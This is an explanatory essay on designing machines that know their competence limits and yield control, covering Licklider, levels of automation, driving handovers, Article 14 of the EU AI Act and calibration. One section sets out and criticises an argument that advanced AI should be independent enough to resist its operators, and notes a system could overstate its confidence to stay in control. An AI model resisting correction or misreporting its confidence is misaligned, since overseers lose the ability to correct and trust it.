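# Human-machine symbiosis as a design goal: machines that know their limits and yield control to people

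## Where the idea comes from and what it asks of a machine

Human-machine symbiosis is a close partnership in which people and machines each do what they do better and depend on each other. As a design goal, it also requires the machine to recognise where its competence ends, tell its users, and give up authority when a person should decide. Authority here means the right to make the final decision, not the job of carrying it out. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed the idea in 1960 for the computers of the day. Engineers have since worked on it in aircraft and cars, and it now shapes how developers build language models and AI agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given text, which lets it answer questions and write on request. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to take actions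 over many steps.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway. It holds its lane and its distance from the vehicle in front, and the driver, with little to do, watches the road less and less. At some roadworks, fresh tarmac covers the lane markings that the car's camera follows, and someone has to steer within a few seconds. If the software has no measure of how well it is reading the road, it may follow a seam in the tarmac towards the barrier. If it detects the problem but simply switches off, nobody is driving for a moment. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) argue in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that supervising a machine takes the person out of the direct control loop, and that the trouble starts when the machine leaves the conditions it was designed for and the person has to drive again. A machine's competence limit is the boundary of the conditions under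 which it performs reliably enough for its task.

### Licklider's partnership

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes its central word from biology. A small wasp pollinates the fig tree, and the wasp's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree cannot reproduce without the insect and the insect cannot eat without the tree. Licklider contrasted this relationship with two kinds of existing system. In older systems, the person supplied all the initiative and direction, and the machine merely extended an arm or an eye. In some newer ones, engineers had tried to automate everything and fallen short, so people did whatever could not feasibly be automated. Licklider called these newer systems "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiosis, since the people in them gave more help than they got. By that standard, the driver in the roadworks is not a partner either, because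 the driver does only what the machine cannot.

Licklider based part of his case for symbiosis on a study of himself. He tracked his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then compared them in seconds. He admitted that a study whose only subject is also the experimenter is weak evidence, but it explains the division of labour he went on to propose.

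People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work between decisions, such as running simulations and testing models against data. People would also handle very unlikely situations, because unlikely events are often common enough, taken together, to matter. If a hundred independent mishaps each affect one journey in a thousand, nearly one journey in ten will have at least one. Computers would do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as was useful, but would have a "clearly secondary status" in those areas.

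Licklider's machine cannot detect its own limits. When it has no routine that fits, people fill the gap. Licklider let the computer evaluate a proposed course of action when there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis, but he did not say who would judge whether there was enough. The omission mattered little in 1960, because computers had a crude substitute for detecting their limits. When a case came up that the programmer had not foreseen, the computer halted and waited, which nobody could miss. A language model does not halt in this way. It can give a fluent answer to a question far outside its competence, and readers cannot tell from the fluency that the question was beyond it.

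He also noticed that people give one another goals, but at the time they gave computers what he called courses, the exact steps in their exact order. He hoped that computers would learn to work from goals too, and AI agents now do. The distinction has become more important since, because an agent with a goal picks its own steps and can end up in a situation that nobody planned for, many steps after a person last gave it an instruction.

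Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever, and thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not be able to do much militarily significant thinking on their own until about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or 500. His assurance that people would set the goals covered only "the early years". Any partnership that assigns roles by ability has this problem, because people who hold authority only for their better judgment lose their claim to it once they no longer judge better. A lasting claim needs another basis, such as the fact that people must live with the consequences, or that they have no reliable way to check a machine's aims.

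### Who does what, and when

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which go to machines. The classic answer predates Licklider's paper and comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which made eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints and defends them. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, strongly and smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. A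 designer who takes the list literally automates whatever machines do better and gives people the rest, which can easily produce another of Licklider's semi-automatic systems.

The list has drawn criticism for decades. Critics cited by de Winter and Dodou object, among other things, that it leaves out fatigue, motivation and learning, has no place for tasks that both people and machines, or neither, can do well, and assigns each task permanently. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker rejected its premise, arguing that handing a task to a computer doesn't remove a human weakness but creates new strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated. De Winter and Dodou answer that the list, whatever its faults as a design method, works as a general theory of automation because it captures the main regularity, which is that machines take over the functions they perform better than people.

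That defence is partly reasonable, but for a machine that is supposed to yield, the objection about time is the serious one. Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do, and software now recognises faces and speech, which were considered human strengths in 1951. The more important problem is that a designer can compare people with machines in general years ahead, but cannot determine then whether a particular car can read a particular stretch of road.

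The 1951 report also warned that people probably could not watch over a complex automatic machine and take control when it broke down, because people with nothing to do grow bored and inattentive. It suggested that machines should monitor people instead. If this is right, a machine that hands back control only at the limit of its competence is relying on a person who is likely to have stopped paying attention.

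Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance. They proposed levels of automation, a scale that ranks systems by how much the machine decides and does without a person. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they were arguing against the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The best-known version of the scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it recommends a single option. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only when its program calls for it. At level 10 it decides everything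 and ignores the person. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters if the operator falls asleep, because the machine then waits at level 5 but proceeds at level 6.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separated the stages of a task, so that a system might gather and analyse information almost alone and still leave the decision to a person. Critics complained that the original levels did not tell designers which one to choose, though Sheridan and Verplank had never intended them to. The limitation that matters here is that a level describes how a system is working at a given moment, while a machine that yields has to move down the scale as it runs, say from level 7 to level 4 when the lane markings disappear.

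Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished two ways of combining a person and a computer. They share control when both work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they work on the task at different times. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, trades control of speed to the car. If the steering wheel also nudges the driver's hands towards the middle of the lane, driver and car share the steering. The driver can then feel where the car is steering, much as a rider feels where a horse is heading, a comparison that designers later turned into a model. De Winter and colleagues don't count a warning light as shared control, because the person still has to make the decision and carry it out alone.

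A robot-arm system under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s is a simple example of trading. The operator could press one button to have the arm unscrew a nut, put it in a box and return control. The arm checked its progress by pulling on the nut. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm kept turning. That test, which a person had devised beforehand, was the machine's only source of information about its situation. At any point the operator could stop everything with a button or take over by pulling on the control stick.

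Sharing and trading lead to different kinds of handover, the transfer of control from machine to person or back. Under traded control, the driver at the roadworks has to take over all the steering at once, whereas under shared control the driver is already steering and the nudges from the wheel can simply fade. Advocates of sharing value it for this reason, since a driver who is already steering can catch an error when the automation suddenly reaches its limits. De Winter and colleagues disagreed about whether to prefer it. Their paper grew out of ten years of classroom debates in which one author argued for shared control and another for traded, but they agree that sharing works better in surroundings of medium complexity and trading in simple ones. Few experiments have compared the two directly, so this conclusion rests more on informed judgment than on measurement.

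### The five steps

A machine that yields control well has to get five things right.

1. Estimate competence. The machine works out how likely it is to perform well on the case in front of it. For the car this means a measure of how well the camera is reading the road, and the measure has to drop before the car drifts.
2. Communicate the estimate. Users need it in a form they can act on. A figure in a log file does nothing for a driver, and an alarm at every faded line soon teaches the driver to ignore alarms.
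3. Decide who should act. Low confidence alone does not justify handing over, because the person may be worse placed than the machine. With two seconds left, the car may do better to brake than to rouse its driver. Passing a case to a person, or to another system, for decision goes by the name of deferral; when an AI agent does it in the middle of a task, by stopping to ask, the name is escalation.
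4. Hand over. The person needs time, attention and some understanding of what has gone wrong. Taking the wheel is quick. Working out why the car gave it up may not be.
5. Accept being stopped. The person may see a danger that the machine has missed, and the machine must then give way even though its own estimate says that all is well. The disposition to accept correction or shutdown is known as corrigibility.

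The last step is needed when the first fails. A machine that is wrong but confident will never start a handover, so a person must be able to start one.

The same steps apply to tasks that involve no physical motion. Suppose an AI agent is clearing out a company's old files and finds a folder it cannot identify. It has to recognize that it does not know what the folder is for and say so plainly. It has to weigh interrupting someone against the risk of deleting the only copy of the accounts. If it asks, it should pass on what it has already found so that the person does not start from nothing. It should stop if the person tells it to leave the whole drive alone.

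### Symbiosis and alignment

These steps leave open whether the machine's aims are good. Alignment, in the sense of giving a machine the right values, is a separate goal, and a machine can meet either goal without the other. For example, a medical program with good aims can misread a scan with complete confidence, and a fraudster can use a program that states exactly how often it is right.

One philosophical argument is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in almost every respect, should be designed for symbiosis instead of alignment. Alignment here has the narrow sense that a system always tries to do what its operators want. If developers achieve this, the operators will hold enormous power, and the system will never refuse them. The first operators may be benevolent, but their intentions can change and other people can replace them, so over a long enough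 period catastrophic misuse becomes almost certain. On this view, misalignment is mainly a danger until engineers learn how to prevent it, while aligned systems remain dangerous for as long as they exist. Legal limits offer weak protection because anyone enforcing them against a leader would also face the system that the leader controls. The conclusion is that liberal democracies, if they allow such systems at all, should tie them to no particular operator and give them enough independence to resist capture, somewhat as universities and constitutional courts are kept independent of governments. People would broadly accommodate the systems' preferences, and the systems would support human welfare and rights.

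The obvious objection is that a partner with bad aims will not yield. A system that can resist a would-be dictator may also resist an engineer trying to repair a fault, and the system itself would have to tell the two apart. Its builders might know that it was not fully aligned without knowing how misaligned it was. The argument does not really escape this objection, since it still depends on developers avoiding catastrophic misalignment and includes the concession that the resulting arrangement could be called aligned under a broader definition of "alignment". It does establish that obedience to an operator is a poor definition of good values. Its use of "symbiosis" also differs considerably from Licklider's, whose computer was secondary in matters of judgment and had no preferences for anyone to accommodate.

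Bad aims would damage the earlier steps as well as the last. A system that stood to gain from staying in control could overstate its confidence, and users who relied on its reports to know when to step in would get no warning.

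## Design rules proposed for people and machines that share control

Most published rules for shared control cover what the machine should show people, when it should ask them, and how they can overrule it. These rules assume that the machine reports honestly, and they don't address the problem of machines with bad aims.

### The horse and its rider

By the end of the twentieth century, airline pilots controlled their aircraft mostly through automatic devices that engineers had added one at a time, often without a plan for the whole cockpit. Pilots could no longer feel through the controls what the aircraft was doing, and its behaviour often puzzled them. In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003), most of them at NASA's Langley Research Center, proposed the horse as a model for better automation in both aircraft and cars.

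A person riding a horse through a crowded park can read a map on the way, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and the rider feels what it is doing through the saddle and reins. A cyclist would have to stop to read the map, because steering takes too much attention. On a tight rein, the rider directs each of the horse's movements closely, as in dressage. On a loose rein, the horse picks its own path while the rider does something else, such as roping cattle. Even then, the rider stays in physical contact with the horse and can correct it or shorten the reins at once.

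To copy this, a designer would build a control that carries information in both directions, such as a motorized stick. The driver pushes the stick to steer, and the stick moves under the driver's hand as the vehicle steers, so the driver always knows where the vehicle is heading. A firmer grip could signal that the driver wants the lead. The vehicle would also gauge how engaged the driver was and adjust its behaviour to match.

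A horse that is unsure where to go may slow down and look for a clear path while it tries to get the rider involved again. The vehicle would likewise become more cautious and stable, and if the driver had collapsed, it would bring itself to safety. At the roadworks, such a car would start to slow as the lane markings faded, and the driver would feel the change through the wheel. Slowing down alerts the driver and, unlike a warning light, also gives them more time to respond.

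Flemisch and colleagues cautioned that horses are not perfect, that riding takes substantial training, and that a horse-like vehicle would still need some vigilance from its driver. They thought it was too early to expect a machine as capable as a horse, though simple versions seemed within reach. A vehicle that lacked a minimum of intelligence and reliability, they warned, might "go lame" or buck. They left open whether driver and vehicle could contribute equally or whether control would tip from one to the other like a seesaw.

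The paper is a sketch that reports no experiment and supports its model only by analogy. The analogy is weakest on the point that matters most for a machine that yields, because horses evolved to sense danger, whereas a car hesitates only if engineers have given it some measure of its own uncertainty. The paper lists robust behaviour under uncertain and incomplete information among the technologies that still needed work.

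### Norman's case against partial automation

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, also used the horse and rider in *The Design of Future Things* (2007). Quinn's (2013) review, *Norman's Design of Future Things*, lists the book's six rules. Designers should provide rich and natural signals, make the machine predictable, and give people a good conceptual model, or workable picture, of how it operates. They should also make its output understandable, keep people continually aware of what it is doing without annoying them, and use signals that map naturally onto what they represent. A parking sensor that beeps faster as the bumper nears a wall follows the last rule, because drivers can interpret it without a manual.

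In the lecture *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*, Norman told students about a shipping accident that shows what happens without such signals. The cruise ship Royal Majesty was about an hour into a trip from Bermuda to Boston when its satellite-navigation antenna came disconnected. The navigation system switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed. It displayed the letters DR in small type and went on giving the ship's position to a hundredth of a minute, or about 60 feet. Some thirty hours later, the ship was about 17 miles off course and ran aground near Nantucket. The system had detected and reported that it was working outside its normal conditions, but the small letters were easy to miss beside a position that still looked exact.

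In the lecture, Norman argued that designers should either automate a function fully, as with a thermostat or anti-skid brakes, or not automate it at all, because partial automation causes the trouble. One example was a Honda lane-keeping system that applied only 80 per cent of the force needed to steer the car back into its lane, so that drivers would not learn to rely on it. If the driver did nothing, the system beeped and then disconnected itself while the car was drifting. Honda sensibly wanted to keep drivers attentive, but the system withdrew its help when they most needed it.

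In a 2007 conference abstract, Norman proposed that where full automation was not yet possible, technology should augment people's abilities "in a symbiotic fashion". The lecture gives an example from the home. Some researchers had built houses that predicted what their occupants wanted and adjusted the lights and heating to match. A Microsoft group in Cambridge instead built a household message board. A father could send it a note from his phone asking for a lift from the station, and whoever went to fetch him could write that on the board so that nobody else set out. The board makes no predictions, so it has no competence limit of the kind that takes people by surprise.

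By 2014 Norman had accepted that cars would be partially automated before they could drive themselves. *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a talk by Norman, explains why that stage is dangerous. Norman shared the 1951 air traffic report's doubts about idle supervisors and added that better automation leaves them even less to do, a problem related to the "ironies" of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. A driver may have only one or two seconds to recover from a failure, whereas an airline crew at altitude may have minutes. Norman therefore wanted "collaboration, not supervision". The driver would continually decide the destination, turns and speed, while the machine handled the exact steering and braking. The machine would also report its own state and, most importantly, tell the driver when it was nearing the limits of its ability. It would do this sparingly,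 because Norman considered too many signals worse than too few.

The requirement for advance warning is sound, and it is the clearest statement in these rules of what a yielding machine should do. The division of labour is less convincing. Choosing a turning every ten minutes gives a driver something to do but doesn't require watching the lane markings. Norman cites a team that built a successful collaborative system for a robotic disaster-rescue contest, but guiding a robot through an unfamiliar task probably holds a person's attention better than an empty motorway does.

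### Commanders and team members

Charles Billings, a physician who studied aviation safety at NASA, argued in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) that pilots must be in command of a flight because they bear the ultimate responsibility for its safety. To command effectively they must be involved, and to be involved they must be informed. They must therefore be able to monitor the automation, which means it has to be predictable. The automation must also monitor the pilots, since people make mistakes too, and each must have information about the other's intended actions. An autopilot built on these principles would show its current mode and what it was about to do next. It would also query an entry that made no sense, such as a descent into high ground.

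The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues took teams as their model in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004). Team members make what the researchers call a basic compact, an often unspoken commitment to pursue shared goals and keep their understanding of the situation aligned. The first challenge is to build machines that can honour this compact. The other nine are based on what team members do for one another. They model one another's intentions, act predictably, accept direction, and make their own status and plans obvious. They also read their colleagues' signals, negotiate over goals, plan together, help direct attention to what matters, and limit the effort needed to coordinate. Klein and colleagues called these challenges because they did not think existing machines could meet them.

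Under the compact, a person or machine that can't finish a job must say so before failing, while there is still time for someone else to take it on. A machine that silently stops contributing has broken the agreement. The AI agent that is clearing out old files would negotiate over goals by pointing out that the instruction to free up space conflicts with the company's duty to keep its accounts, rather than settling the conflict by itself.

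The command and teamwork approaches support many of the same features but handle disagreement differently. Billings gave the pilot the last word because the pilot carries the responsibility. A team member who negotiates may press a point and expect an answer, which takes time. Klein and colleagues also noted a conflict within their own list, in that a machine that adapts to people and circumstances can become harder for people to predict. The horse that adjusts to its rider's level of attention has the same drawback.

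### When the software is in doubt

In early 1997 two computer scientists held several public debates about whether software should take the initiative. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab advocated software agents that act unprompted, based on knowledge of the user's interests. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland wanted software that users understand and direct themselves. He favoured what he called direct manipulation, in which the screen shows the objects and possible actions and the person chooses among them, for example by dragging a file to the bin. He gives his side of the argument in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

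Maes's agents left users more control than the debate might suggest. *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (Maes, 1994) describes assistants that assigned a confidence level to each prediction of what the user would do, for instance with an incoming email. Users set two thresholds to decide in advance how confident an agent had to be before it could act. Above the higher threshold, the agent acted on its own and kept a record the user could inspect. Between the two, it made a suggestion and waited. Direct manipulation didn't need such thresholds because the machine never took control.

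Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued that the two approaches belonged together. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles and illustrates them with LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to arrange meetings mentioned in it. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want help, and weighed the benefits of acting against the drawbacks of interrupting or guessing wrong. One principle is to match the precision of a service to the program's uncertainty. If LookOut could work out the date and time of a meeting, it drafted the appointment. If it could not, it opened the calendar at the day or week that seemed relevant and left the rest to the user. Other principles call for easy ways to start the service, dismiss it and correct its results.

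Twenty years later, Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft condensed more than 150 published recommendations into eighteen. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) groups them by when they apply: at first use, during normal use, when the system is wrong, and over time. At first use, designers should make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. When the system is wrong, users should be able to dismiss or correct it easily. Another guideline in this group, "scope services when in doubt", calls for the system to ask what the user meant or do less when it is unsure. The team had 49 design practitioners check the guidelines against 20 popular products. The exercise showed that designers could recognise the guidelines in real software, but it did not measure whether products that followed them led to fewer mistakes.

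Horvitz and the Microsoft team were mainly concerned with uncertainty about what the user wants. A machine can also reach the limit of its competence when the user's goal is clear. The driver at the roadworks plainly wants to stay on the road, but the car cannot reliably tell where the road is. Doing less is still a good response if the service can be divided. A car that has lost the lane markings but can still measure the distance to the vehicle in front could warn the driver, hand over the steering and keep control of the braking. An agent that cannot identify a folder could list it as a candidate for deletion instead of deleting it.

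After defending direct manipulation, Shneiderman argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy* (2020) that human control and computer automation are separate dimensions and that good designs can be high on both. This contradicts a common reading of the levels of automation, in which a machine can gain control only if a person loses it. His favourite example is the digital camera, which sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer composes the picture and decides when to take it. In his *Issues in Science and Technology* essay, he calls for "greater human control of ever-increasing automation" and prefers to describe machines as "supertools" rather than teammates and partners. On that point he disagrees with Klein and with Norman's idea of collaboration.

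The camera example shows that automation and human control are compatible when the person and the machine make different decisions, but it leaves open what happens when both make the same one. If a car is about to brake and the driver is about to accelerate, only one can prevail. Shneiderman blames designs that put autonomy first for failures including stock-market flash crashes and the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. These cases show that such designs can fail badly, but judging which approach is safer would also require a count of failures in systems under close human control.

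### The power to intervene

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and border control. In the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, such a system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed, can build the necessary measures into it, specify measures for the organisation that will use it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

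- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt.

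These duties fall on people and companies. Article 14 requires that overseers can understand the system's limits, but it does not explicitly require the system to detect when it has reached one. A provider could comply by documenting the conditions under which the system performs badly. The overseer would then have to notice when those conditions arise, which takes the vigilance that Norman considered beyond most people. The requirement to be aware of automation bias has a similar weakness, because knowing about a bias does not necessarily protect anyone from it.

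No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. It would have applied to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. That regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline (2025) attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies, which had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that would help companies comply.

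Cars fall largely outside these provisions. The AI Act leaves the detailed rules for cars and some other products to existing safety laws, and under artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 14 is not among the few articles that apply directly to those products. It can still affect cars indirectly, because the European Commission's *Article 109* amends the EU's vehicle-safety regulation to require officials to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write detailed rules for AI safety components in cars.

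Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls for finer control over automation than a stop button provides. An intervention temporarily changes what an automated process does, after which the process resumes. For example, if small children come past while a car is parking itself, the driver can pause it until they have gone. If the car is about to roll over the watering area around a tree, the driver can take the controls for a while, or make the car turn back at a greater distance from the tree just this once. The driver could also stand in front of the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle. A system is intervenable if its interface supports the whole range of such actions, shows people which are available, and makes it obvious when the automation has taken over again.

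Herrmann applies the idea to decisions as well as motion. If software predicts that a factory pump is about to fail, the operator might deliberately ignore the warning, with a spare pump ready, to find out how reliable the predictions are. Such interventions teach people where a machine's competence ends, which a list of limitations in a manual may not do. They should also be rare, because a system that needs constant correction should be replaced or reconfigured. Herrmann adds that a person who intervenes should know why the machine is going wrong. The parking car may have a dirty camera, which the person can clean, or it may have no concept of a watering area, which cleaning won't fix.

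An overseer needs more than access to the controls to be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises earlier work that set four conditions: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three achievements, each harder than the last. An overseer may take over when the machine fails or reaches the limits of its competence, may catch errors while it still appears to be working, or may combine with it so well that the two outperform either alone. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Norman had joked about this illusion in *The Design of Future Things* (2007), which ends with rules supposedly written by machines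 for dealing with people. One of the rules is to make people think they are in control.

Opponents of autonomous weapons had raised the same worry. Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report, and that the term was central to United Nations talks by the following year. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later derived two conditions for such control from a theory of moral responsibility. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, and someone who understands the system must be answerable for what it does. These conditions do not require a person to operate the machine from moment to moment, so the designers and managers of an automated car may share control of it.

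This is a useful correction to rules that consider only the person at the controls. But it remains vague as a guide to design, and Liu and Xu acknowledge that the term has no universally accepted definition and that governments disagree about how to put it into practice. They propose tying authority to risk. AI may decide routine matters alone, people must supervise it when the risk is moderate, and it should only support human decisions when the risk is high. However, risk is a poor guide to who is better placed to act. Emergency braking, for example, is a high-risk decision that a person is often too slow to make.

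### A cruise control that drops out

Adaptive cruise control from the mid-2000s is a simple test case for the rules. On a clear road it held the speed the driver had set, but it switched itself off below about 30 miles per hour. In *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (2005), a column in the magazine Interactions, Norman calls the cut-off arbitrary and suggests that manufacturers were probably worried about their lawyers.

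Suppose traffic slows from 50 miles per hour to a crawl. The system brakes smoothly until the car reaches 30, then stops braking while the gap is still closing. At that speed a car covers 44 feet a second, so a driver two seconds behind the next vehicle has 88 feet to spare and could use half of it working out why the car is no longer slowing.

Under all these rules, the system should not cut off silently. Billings would keep the driver informed, Klein and colleagues would make the machine's status and intentions obvious, and Norman would have it warn the driver as it approached its limit. Some real dashboards fell well short of this. Norman pointed out in the lecture that their light showed only that the driver had armed the cruise control, and stayed on after a touch of the brakes had suspended it. Even if the requirements in Article 14 applied, they would not necessarily have helped. The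 handbook could state the cut-off speed and the brake pedal could override the system, but the cut-off would still surprise the driver in the slowing traffic.

The rules conflict over what to build instead. Under the horse-and-rider model, the car would brake harder as it neared 30, the pedal would press against the driver's foot, and the system would not give up control until the driver had responded. Under Norman's early rule, the manufacturer would either extend the system to all speeds or leave it out. Horvitz's principle suggests giving the car part of the task and leaving the rest to the driver, and Mercedes-Benz had announced something close to that. Its new system would brake the car to a standstill, but the driver had to press the accelerator to move off again. This was a sensible division, because the car could not detect a red light or a pedestrian, and waiting for the driver unnecessarily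 usually does less harm than setting off into a crossing.

Extending the range did not remove the competence limit, though. Norman noted that if the car in front was the last to get through a traffic light, the new system would follow it through. The old limit was crude, but the car could always detect it by measuring its own speed. It could not detect the traffic light, so it could not warn that it had reached the new limit.

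In another of Norman's stories, a friend was driving in slow traffic near San Diego with the system on. When he left the motorway, the car detected nothing ahead and accelerated to motorway speed on the exit road. The system had resumed its set speed as designed, but the driver had forgotten that it was on. Herrmann's interventions also end with the automation resuming, which explains the insistence that people must be able to tell when it has done so. The engineers to whom Norman told the story first blamed the driver, then proposed having the navigation system recognise exits, which Norman doubted it would always do.

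Warnings are also difficult to design. Traffic that hovers around 30 miles per hour would set off an alert every few seconds, and the driver would soon stop listening or switch the system off. Norman's rule about awareness without annoyance, Horvitz's concern for the user's attention, and Klein's concern for the time and effort that coordination takes are all reasons to avoid frequent alerts, but none of them specifies how many are too many. A camera that tracked the driver's eyes could limit alerts to moments of inattention, but the system would then be less predictable, because the driver would hear a warning on some occasions and not on others for no obvious reason.

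The proposals differ most on what should happen when the driver's actions conflict with the car's. Billings and Shneiderman favour the person. Flemisch and colleagues let the vehicle depart from the driver's wishes for good reason, as long as it clearly communicates the danger and its plan. In his Interactions column, Norman describes a car that calculates that it can escape a collision only by accelerating while the driver is braking, and notes that there is no time to ask. A rule that gives people final control must either include an exception for such cases or allow the collision.

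Most of these remedies also depend on a measure of how close the machine is to its limit. The cruise control had one only because an engineer had set the limit at a fixed speed. A car can give notice before its speed reaches 30 miles per hour because the speedometer reads that speed continuously. No such gauge exists for fading lane markings, an unfamiliar folder or a question outside a language model's knowledge, so the machine has to estimate how close it is to its limit.

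## How a machine can estimate where its competence ends

Designers can set the limit of a machine's competence in advance, as the cruise control's engineers did with its 30-mile-an-hour cut-off. They can also have the machine estimate how likely it is to be right in each case, and self-driving cars need both methods.

### Limits that designers declare

The declared limit of an automated vehicle is its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the traffic. One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a vehicle that may operate only within a set area, in daylight and at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a system that may drive only in slow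 motorway traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction work. An international standard, which iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* summarises, sets a common format for describing such domains.

A declared domain gives engineers something definite to test. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, they may have to narrow the domain if they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within it. The vehicle must detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold, then hand control to a driver or reach a safe state. But to detect that lane markings are no longer good, for example, it relies on camera software whose own reliability is in doubt.

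### Confidence and calibration

A machine-learning system that sorts things into classes usually gives each possible class a numerical confidence score. Handwriting-recognition software, for example, might give 90 per cent to "7" and 8 per cent to "1". A language model can also state its confidence in words. These estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When a system is calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right.

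The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. An evaluator groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a machine gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 75 right, then gives 100 answers at 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 for the first group and zero for the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

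That small figure does not show that all the miscalibration is in the answers people are most likely to trust, where a user who expects ten mistakes gets 25. Even a score of zero would not by itself make the confidence figures useful. The machine got 135 of its 200 answers right, so it could achieve perfect calibration by attaching 67.5 per cent confidence to every answer, but users would then have no way to tell which answers to check.

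The original figures at least separate better answers from worse ones. The machine gets 65 of 200 answers wrong (32.5 per cent) if it answers everything, but 25 of 100 (25 per cent) if it answers only the half it is more confident about. Halving the share of cases it answers, called its coverage, therefore lowers the error rate by 7.5 percentage points. Someone else must handle the other 100 cases, 60 of which the machine would have got right.

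### The reject option

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to answer is slightly older than Licklider's paper. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out how a machine should read characters corrupted by poor printing or electrical noise. The design had a channel for each character and a rejection channel for cases the machine should not try to read. Chow used statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a loss to each kind of outcome and looks for the system with the lowest expected loss, or the one that makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate.

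In its modern form, Chow's rule compares a single probability with a threshold. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection. If the most likely answer has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the machine should answer only when p is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets c to 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. The estimate of p doesn't have to be exact, since 0.88 and 0.96 are both above the threshold. Abstention, which means declining to answer or act because confidence is too low, still mostly works this way.

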